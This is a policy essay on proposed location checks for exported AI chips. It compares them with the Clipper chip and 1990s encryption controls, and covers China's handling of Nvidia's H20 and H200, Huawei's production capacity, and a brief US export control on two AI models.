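Nvidia responded publicly five days after the summons with a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It called Clipper a policy and technical failure and said that Nvidia's chips had no back doors or kill switches and should not have them. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. But Nvidia accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

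Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, whether or not it was right. It expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Tech Edition (2025) noted that China had provided 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the previous financial year. In one post, Nvidia could reassure Beijing that the chips had no hidden controls and urge Washington not to require any. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, says in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that Nvidia will "say anything to keep selling chips".

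Nvidia's interest does not make its argument wrong. A bigger weakness is that the post criticizes kill switches and back doors but never mentions the location checks the bill would have required.

### Clipper's security record and location checks

The post claimed that Clipper had exploitable flaws, created central points of weakness, and damaged users' trust. In reply to the "Clipper Chip 2.0" charge, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm said that location checks read no data, can run in software, are public, and are run by companies.

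**An exploitable flaw.** Nvidia wrote that Clipper's flaws could let malicious parties "tamper with the software". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which has long opposed encryption back doors, went further and said the 1994 flaw allowed unauthorised access through the back door. This is wrong because the flaw, which Blaze found, let users evade police eavesdropping but exposed nobody's calls. The closest equivalent in an AI chip would be a trick that made a smuggled chip appear to be in its permitted location, which would be a problem for BIS but not for honest customers.

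The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law has a better argument, which is that new code could add risk. American and allied governments use the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location check might learn where sensitive systems are, or break in and disable them. The advocacy arm replies that the check could arrive as a software update, use secure channels that Nvidia already operates, and run separately from the customer's work, much as temperature monitoring does. This makes the added risk look small, though not zero.

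Nvidia could also fix a mistake in the software after selling the chip, which nobody could do with Clipper's permanent keys. But the reply that this is "just a software update" gets weaker if Congress or the Commerce Department later wants checks that can withstand a determined cheat.

Clipper's two escrow databases would together have held the key to every chip. Nvidia was right to call this a central vulnerability, although it cited no case of anyone exploiting it. A thief who broke into a landmark server would get much less. The server would have each chip's location to within about 50 miles, by the advocacy arm's figure, and could not read the chip's data or stop the chip from working.

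A list of every American AI chip abroad would still interest foreign spies. But Nvidia already has a much more powerful central control, since it can issue new firmware for its chips. Someone who forged those updates could do far more damage than someone who broke into the location system, and that risk exists with or without the Chip Security Act.

Nvidia also listed hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and casino machines among the products that use its GPUs. Most of these would fall outside Huizenga's version of the bill, which covers only data-centre chips.

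The reply is least convincing on lost trust. The advocacy arm contrasts a transparent process with Clipper, which it calls a secret government programme. But Clipper's main secret was its cipher, and many people who rejected the chip understood what it did.

Leaving location data with companies may not reassure foreign customers either, since the US government can order an American company to hand over its records. The advocacy arm said the data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That is no longer accurate, because the June 2026 version of the bill would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each exported chip's location and user.

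The advocacy arm also quotes Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but omits the word "optional", which comes before "software features" in Nvidia's post. The omission matters because a legal requirement would take away the option, and a check that owners could turn off would not catch smugglers. Intel's serial number lost much of its usefulness because owners could turn it off. Nvidia has since moved away from its position by making location tracking a condition for some foreign cloud companies.

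For a location check alone, I think the advocacy arm has the better of the argument on data and on technical risk, but not on trust. Its replies are much weaker for the other controls that people have proposed:

| Reply | If the control is a usage meter | If the control is a kill switch |
|---|---|---|
| It reads no data | partly lapses, because the meter records how much computing the customer does | still true, but the customer's fear is losing the use of the chip |
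| It can run in software | doubtful, because the owner could falsify the record | doubtful, because a smuggler could remove the switch |
| It is public and company-run | true, but the company would learn about its customers' business | gives little comfort, because the company could stop the customer's work |

Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is strongest when applied to a kill switch, because one stolen credential might stop thousands of chips at once. That could kill people if the chips were running in a hospital or a power network.

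These controls had a basis in actual proposals. The Senate's original bill told the Commerce and Defense departments to study ways "to modify the functionality" of chips that someone had obtained illegally. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says that manufacturers would "in effect" have to install a kill switch, but this treats a study as a requirement. The center also points to a January 2024 proposal from the think tank RAND for expiring licences, each good for a set amount of processing. CPO Magazine found language in the bill authorising other mechanisms for "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the commerce secretary approved. A customer could reasonably worry that further requirements would follow location checks.

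### From the H20 to the H200

Chinese officials began discouraging purchases without waiting for Nvidia's documents. By 12 August they had sent notices to a range of companies, warning most strongly against using H20s for government or national-security work, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to halt new orders on security grounds, according to Notebookcheck.

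Chinese state media also criticized Nvidia. An account linked to the broadcaster CCTV said the H20 was not environmentally friendly, advanced, or safe, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025). The *People's Daily* ran an opinion piece headlined "How can we trust you, Nvidia?"

On 8 December 2025, Trump offered to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the other American chips then allowed for sale in China. Four days after Trump's offer, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said the Chinese were "rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)).

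Chinese regulators were discussing a system in which companies would apply to buy H200s and explain why Chinese suppliers could not meet their needs, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted by Trivium China (2025). But early in 2026 H200s were stuck at the border and some companies were looking at the black market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. By mid-May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, and none had received any.

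Beijing eased its restrictions slightly that summer. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of Nvidia chips to train AI models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese processors for running the models. In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that the state planning commission had to approve every purchase and that regulators wanted buyers to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong.

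By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to ship more. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

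Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was about 2 percent of its total revenue for the quarter, which was $115.8 billion according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The 2 percent leaves out Nvidia's other products, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 13 percent. Nvidia still doubled its revenue in a year despite losing most of its sales of advanced chips to China.

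### Why Beijing held the chips back

Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that complied with the export rules. At list price, those chips were worth over $35 billion, nearly 15 times the quarter's licensed H200 sales, though that figure counts chips ordered rather than delivered.

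Private customers mostly declined to buy Clipper telephones, although the American government wanted them to. Chinese customers were willing to buy Nvidia's chips, but their government obstructed the purchases. When officials must approve each purchase, sales mostly reflect the officials' views.

Some of the officials' distrust was probably genuine. Any government might avoid a rival's chips in military and security work, even without proof of a back door, and the H20 guidance was strictest for that work. Chinese officials had given government offices a similar warning about the Pentium III in 1999, while ordinary sales continued. The H200 chips had to travel from Taiwan through the United States so that Washington could collect its 25 percent, and The Standard reports that this detour made Beijing uneasy about tampering or hidden vulnerabilities.

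But fear of hidden features does not explain the details very well. A tracker or kill switch would work just as well in Hong Kong. There is also no obvious security reason to trust an American chip to train a valuable AI model but prefer a Chinese one to run it.

Support for Chinese chipmakers explains more of these details. Beijing claimed that Chinese processors could match the H20, so China should have lost little by refusing it. Officials made exceptions for training, where Chinese companies had nothing as good as the H200. They were also backing domestic suppliers with incentives of up to $70 billion, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. In May 2026 Trump gave the same explanation, saying that China "chose not to" approve the purchases because "they want to develop their own" (Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking H200 purchases*).

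Support for domestic chips is hard to separate fully from distrust of the United States. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the ban three months later. Even a Chinese company that did not suspect a secret switch in the chip could see that the American government was able to cut off its supply. Self-reliance protects against both dangers. The State Council's two new supply-chain rules led to a government-wide search for foreign dependencies in critical technology.

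American licensing terms were probably a smaller obstacle. Chinese buyers had to show that they had adequate security procedures and promise not to divert the chips to military use. Nvidia had to certify that it had enough stock in the United States before it could export any, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). These conditions may have slowed the first shipments, but they do not explain why 600,000 chips reached Hong Kong and then waited for Beijing's approval.

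Lutnick's remarks may explain the timing in 2025. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, Chinese officials found the remarks "insulting", and three regulators, including the Cyberspace Administration, worked together to push companies towards Chinese chips. The Cyberspace Administration could have been both angry about Lutnick and worried about back doors, but the report makes the summons weaker evidence of a purely technical concern.

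### Accusations without a mandate

No American law required location checks when the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia, and none had done so by early December 2026. China's treatment of the H20 and H200 therefore cannot show how customers respond to chips with compulsory checks.

The episode shows that a proposal alone can provoke an accusation. The regulator cited the lawmakers' demands as a reason to question chips already on sale, which supports Nvidia's argument that talk of built-in controls can hurt American companies abroad. Foreign sellers of encryption spread similar stories about American products in the 1990s.

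It also suggests that dropping the bill would not win back much Chinese trust. Beijing acted against Micron two years before the Chip Security Act was introduced, and it would still want to support domestic chipmakers. A mandate could still make things worse for Nvidia. Nvidia can now deny that its chips must report their location for the US government's benefit. If the bill became law, Nvidia would have to explain the difference between a location check and a back door to every customer who had heard the Chinese accusation.

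### Buyers outside China

The checks are aimed mainly at smuggling through third countries, so the reactions of customers in the Gulf, South-East Asia, India and Europe would be a better test than Beijing's. The two sides of the American debate predict opposite reactions from those customers.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expects slower chips and worries about privacy and data sovereignty to push some countries towards other suppliers, including Chinese ones. Its point about speed depends on the checks needing extra components and power. New hardware might need them, but a firmware update that occasionally signs a random number should have little effect on speed. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, also says that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive.

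The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm argues that location checks would increase exports. If Washington cannot tell where chips go, it may restrict sales to any country with a smuggling problem, and customers there will have a reason to try Chinese chips. AI Frontiers similarly argues that location checks could make it easier to approve large sales to "swing states", countries on good terms with both the United States and China.

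A Malaysian cloud company that could buy the same chips without the check would gain nothing from being tracked, but it might ask for the check if the alternative were a refused licence or a year's delay. The advocacy arm's argument therefore works only if Washington approves more sales in return.

Some operators use Fleet Intelligence voluntarily, which shows that they do not mind Nvidia knowing where their chips are, at least when they get free management software. They may feel differently about showing the results to American auditors, which Nvidia now expects foreign cloud companies to do.

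Even if those companies comply, it will be hard to tell whether they find the tracking acceptable or just lack alternatives. A company that needs Nvidia's chips this year might agree to the tracking and start testing a competitor's chips for its next data centre. By early December 2026, only days after Nvidia announced the condition, its customers had hardly had time to do either.

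## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The economic warning about location checks is that foreign customers would switch to suppliers outside the reach of American law, and the rule would then cover too few AI chips to be worth having. In the 1990s, a customer who wanted strong encryption could switch in an afternoon by downloading a program.

Buyers could easily switch away from American encryption products because skilled programmers almost anywhere could write a substitute, the American restrictions made the products worse, and other supplier countries had looser rules. The criminals and foreign governments that American agencies most wanted to listen to could also avoid the weakened products. AI chips resemble encryption software much more on some of these points than on others.

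### Copying a program and making a chip

SSLeay, the free encryption library from Brisbane, began as the work of one programmer. Once it was finished, copies cost almost nothing to make, so a few volunteers could supply the whole world.

Every AI chip needs its own silicon, memory and factory time. Chipmakers print the circuits with lithography machines, and American export controls keep the most advanced of these out of China. Epoch AI, an AI research group, expects this to hold back SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. Until at least 2030, SMIC will probably fit about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

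Large chips are also harder to make than small ones, because one defect can ruin a chip and a bigger area is more likely to contain one. Epoch calculates that if 70 percent of a factory's phone processors were usable, only 12 percent of the largest AI chips made there would be.

In 2026 the tightest limit on Huawei was memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, and Chinese factories were only beginning to produce it in quantity. Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect, but Epoch expected that stockpile to run out during the year. Huawei seems to have designed one version of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, around slower memory that was easier to get.

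### How much China can supply

Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Its estimates for 2026 are:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillions of low-precision operations a second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |

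Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4 percent as much computing power, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, so including its domestic rivals would not raise the figure much.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, seems to exaggerate Nvidia's lead over Huawei when it argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

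In November 2026, Cottier and Bye used satellite images of cooling equipment, along with Huawei's chip sales, to estimate the capacity of the company's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

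Horinger will probably fall further behind the largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, 74 percent more than in August 2026. But the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued for the same 18 months, that capacity would grow about sixfold, and Horinger's would drop from 7 percent of it to about 2 percent.

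Huawei is closing its overall memory gap with Nvidia but falling further behind in chip speed. Counting only the memory that Chinese factories make for Huawei, Epoch expects Nvidia's memory advantage to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia's newer chips will increase its lead in speed per chip from about 7 times to 17.5 times. Together, these changes would raise Huawei's output from domestic memory from about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's output to about 1 percent.

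On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030. That would be at least 13 times what it made in 2026, but no more than 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These forecasts could be wrong, particularly about smuggled memory, which Epoch calls highly speculative. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters, though it admitted that it could not keep up with demand.

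According to Epoch, Chinese AI companies are increasingly using domestic chips. But DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that DeepSeek also ran its finished models mostly on Western hardware.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims more success, saying it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China set out to test that claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, and to accept higher costs on domestic ones when they can't.

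### What leaving would cost a customer

A company that switched from a 40-bit American browser to 128-bit foreign software in the 1990s got a better product, sometimes for free, whereas switching from Nvidia chips to Huawei's would usually mean getting a worse one.

Suppose a company wants to buy 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips at about $40,000 each, or $40 million in total. It would need 6,750 of the stronger version of Huawei's Ascend 950 to get the same peak arithmetic speed. At the price Epoch assumes, about $20,000 each, those would cost $135 million. The company would pay $95 million more to avoid a location check, before counting the electricity or the work of moving to Huawei's less mature software.

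That calculation overstates Nvidia's advantage for some kinds of work. When a model generates an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than doing arithmetic. Two of these Ascend chips together move as much data per second as one B300 and cost about the same. A customer who mainly wants to run existing models could therefore switch away from Nvidia at a much lower cost than one who wants to train a new model.

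The check itself should cost very little. The highest estimate for a worldwide network of landmark servers was $12.5 million a year, which is $12.50 per chip if spread over a million exported chips, a tiny fraction of a chip's price. Customers would also face audits and false alarms when a chip went offline.

A bigger drawback is the risk that a future government will demand a way to shut the chips down. For the company in the example, this risk alone would rarely justify paying $95 million to protect $40 million worth of chips. But a hospital or a bank could lose far more from an interruption than the chips are worth. And where Ascend chips cost no more for the same work, even a small risk might change the decision.

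Clipper was harder to sell than a chip with a location check would be. Its customers had to accept key escrow in a device that few of them wanted. AI companies badly want Nvidia's chips, and a location check would barely slow them. A kill switch would bring back much of Clipper's problem, because it would make the chip less dependable for the buyer.

### Rules in other supplier countries

In the 1990s the United States could not get other governments to adopt key recovery, and even the Wassenaar limits of 1998 did not apply to free software or to Israel. Cooperation on hardware had been closer. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. But Japan objected that the United States had acted alone in loosening the limits in 1993, and relaxed its own controls less, according to *High Performance Computers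 and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003).

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, so Washington does not need its allies to require location checks too, but it needs their help to limit the supply of Chinese alternatives. TSMC is Taiwanese, two of the three big makers of HBM are South Korean, and the most important suppliers of chipmaking machines include Dutch and Japanese companies. If one of these governments let its companies sell freely to China, Huawei's output could grow much faster than Epoch expects.

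*Hard Then, Harder Now* gives reasons to doubt that such cooperation will last. It examines CoCom, the group through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom's members faced a common military threat, yet in the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machinery that helped it build quieter submarines. America's allies worry less about China than they did about the Soviet Union, and they have more trade to lose. The list of controlled goods also tends to grow, which gives allies more reasons to object.

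Chip export controls already have gaps. Epoch notes that American rules restrict the sale to China of Lam Research's machine for etching connections through stacked chips, while Japan's Tokyo Electron can still sell its version there. Epoch also reports that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of silicon wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024.

Leaks like these have a more limited effect than the release of PGP did, because a smuggled wafer yields a fixed number of chips. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, it would make only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

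### Who could avoid the check

A criminal who did not want a Clipper telephone could buy another kind, or encrypt his messages with PGP, without giving up anything important. A smuggler supplying a Chinese AI company has a harder problem, because the chips his customer wants are the ones with the location check. He can keep them offline or try to fool the landmark servers, but no other supplier sells an equally good chip without the check.

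His customer can more easily rent computing power abroad, which location checks would not detect. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the foreign computing power that China can use over the Internet at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the chips Huawei was expected to make that year. The forecast for the end of 2027 is 2.8 million.

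The comparison with Clipper holds quite well here because both policies burden many honest customers to reach a smaller group that has a legal or nearly legal alternative. Washington can restrict part of that alternative with rules on cloud rentals, as it began to do in November 2026, but those rules depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are.

### How far coverage could fall

Customers can leave only if someone has other chips to sell them. Suppose the world uses 100 units of AI computing power. Chips subject to the rule, or governed chips, supply 90 units and other chips supply 10, so coverage is 90 percent. Now suppose the rule makes customers for 30 percent of the governed computing power, or 27 units, want to leave.

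If other suppliers could make as many chips as anyone wanted, all 27 units would move, leaving 63 units supplied by governed chips and reducing coverage to 63 percent. Free software worked roughly this way. But if other suppliers had only 5 spare units, only 5 could move, and coverage would fall to 85 percent. Customers for the other 22 units would stay even if they disliked the rule.

With total demand fixed at 100 units,

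coverage = 90% − the smaller of 27% and the spare capacity.

| Spare capacity of other suppliers | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 units | 90% |
| 5 units | 85% |
| 10 units | 80% |
| 20 units | 70% |
| 27 units or more | 63% |

If total demand stayed constant and spare capacity started at 5 units and doubled every year, everyone who wanted to leave could do so within three years. If demand also doubled every year, spare capacity would stay at 5 percent of the market and coverage at 85 percent. If demand grew by half each year while spare capacity doubled, coverage would take about six years to fall to 63 percent. The warning starts to apply when other suppliers grow faster than the market for long enough to have chips left over.

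Huawei had few or no chips to spare in 2026 because it could not meet its existing customers' demand. Even in Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei's entire output would equal 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's 2028 production. If customers for 30 percent of governed chips wanted to leave, as in the example, Huawei could meet about half of their demand, but only if it sold nothing in China and Nvidia's production stopped growing after 2028.

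While chips are scarce, the example probably overstates the fall in coverage, because when one customer leaves Nvidia, another may be waiting to buy the same chips. If all 27 units' worth of customers left and new customers took their place, governed chips would still supply 90 units, out of a larger total of 127, and coverage would be 71 percent instead of 63.

However, a worldwide average can hide an early loss in one country. Huawei has been exploring AI chip sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). A few tens of thousands of chips would hardly change global coverage but could supply several large data centres in a small market. Beijing might accept a slightly worse shortage at home to supply them.

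How much of the chip market Washington's rule needs to cover depends on its purpose. If the aim is to stop American chips from reaching China illegally, a Malaysian company that buys from Huawei costs Nvidia a sale but doesn't create another smuggling route for Nvidia's chips. If governments wanted to track all large-scale AI training, every customer who stopped buying American chips would reduce the share of computing power they could monitor. An export rule couldn't track all training by itself anyway, because it wouldn't cover chips inside the United States.

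### James Lewis and the computer limits of the 1990s

The best argument against relying on Nvidia's lead is that American suppliers have lost such leads before. James Lewis, a technology-policy specialist, makes this argument in an essay for the think tank CEPA, which he later republished as *H200*. He argues that American officials repeatedly underestimated how well other countries could replace what the United States refused to sell them.

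Several of his examples are physical products that were hard to make. When Washington restricted satellite parts, the European Union subsidised its own suppliers, and foreign manufacturers advertised their satellites as free of American controls. When Washington refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey developed its own and became a major exporter. The need for factories gave the American companies more time than software companies had, but it did not protect them from foreign competition.

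His closest precedent for AI chips is the attempt to limit exports of powerful computers. The government rated them in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). In 1992 an exporter needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2001 most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000, at least ten times that limit. The government had to keep raising the threshold, which by August 2000 was 28,000 for countries such as China and Russia.

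Buyers could also get around the limit by connecting ordinary computers. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit, from readily available parts. An Indian research centre had one. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory said that clusters were harder to run than to build, but that people in China and India had the expertise to build them.

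Lewis had drawn this conclusion by 2001, when his report for the think tank CSIS recommended ending all export controls on computer hardware and concentrating on military software instead. Two Republican senators, Fred Thompson and John Warner, replied that this would give other countries "the means to catch up", according to Washington Technology's *Study* (2002).

Huawei now uses a version of the same trick. It plans to connect up to 8,192 Ascend chips in one system to make up for their weakness, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. But buyers in 2000 could build a cluster from computers that American companies sold to anyone. Huawei has to produce the weaker chips itself and doesn't have enough of them. AI also depends more on computing power than early nuclear weapons did. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, as McLoughlin and Fergusson point out, whereas training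 a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of AI chips.

Lewis's encryption example is weaker than his satellite example. He writes that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the controls ended, after which the Americans won. But in 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets. And if American companies recovered so quickly, the controls did less lasting damage than the warning about AI chips implies.

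He says the computer controls prompted China to invest in its own chip industry, which now ranks third in the world. This is plausible, but he does not estimate how much China would have invested anyway. Export controls may also delay a rival's progress. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export-control effort, estimated in 1978 that restrictions on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. His role gave him an interest in believing the controls worked, though exporters who doubt it are also interested parties.

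The evidence is better for the part of Lewis's argument that concerns software. Nvidia's programming tools improved because leading AI companies used them and exposed their faults. Epoch thinks export controls could give Huawei the same benefit by pushing Chinese developers onto its chips. Extra demand can't raise Huawei's production much while memory is scarce, but it could make each chip more useful.

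Lewis mostly writes about refused sales, however, and a location check is a condition on a permitted sale. A country that can buy the best chips with a condition attached has less reason to pay for its own than a country that can't buy them at all. Supporters of location checks also expect them to lead to more approved exports. Suppose in the coverage example the rule drove away 5 units of demand but led Washington to approve 10 units of sales it would otherwise have refused. American suppliers would sell 95 units instead of 90.

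This reply works better for third countries than for China, where the main American worry is what buyers would do with the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Refusing those sales might strengthen Huawei in the long run, but allowing them would strengthen Chinese AI companies immediately, and a location check can't settle that choice.

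### Eighteen days without two AI models

An AI model is closer to 1990s encryption than a chip is, because a company can copy it easily. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models, ordering the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

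Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Encryption companies had similarly argued that comparable products were already available abroad, but GPT-5.5 came from an American competitor, so the government could have restricted it too.

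The order went beyond earlier export rules. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

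On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and four days later it withdrew the controls on both models. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

A sponsored article published by ISACA, a professional association, compares the order with the investigation of PGP and argues that governments can't put export controls on mathematics. But users abroad had their own copies of PGP, which the US government could not recall. Anthropic's customers used Fable 5 on computers that the company controlled, so the order took effect almost at once. How well export controls on software work depends on who holds the copies, as well as on how easy they are to make.

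The order repeated one mistake of the 1990s by taking a product away from Americans under a rule about foreigners. Customers could switch to a competing model far more easily than a data centre could replace its chips. Eighteen days was too short to show how many would have left for good, and the order did not apply to chips. But foreign buyers recently saw Washington cut off an American AI product overnight, which makes it harder to believe a promise that a location check will never become a kill switch.
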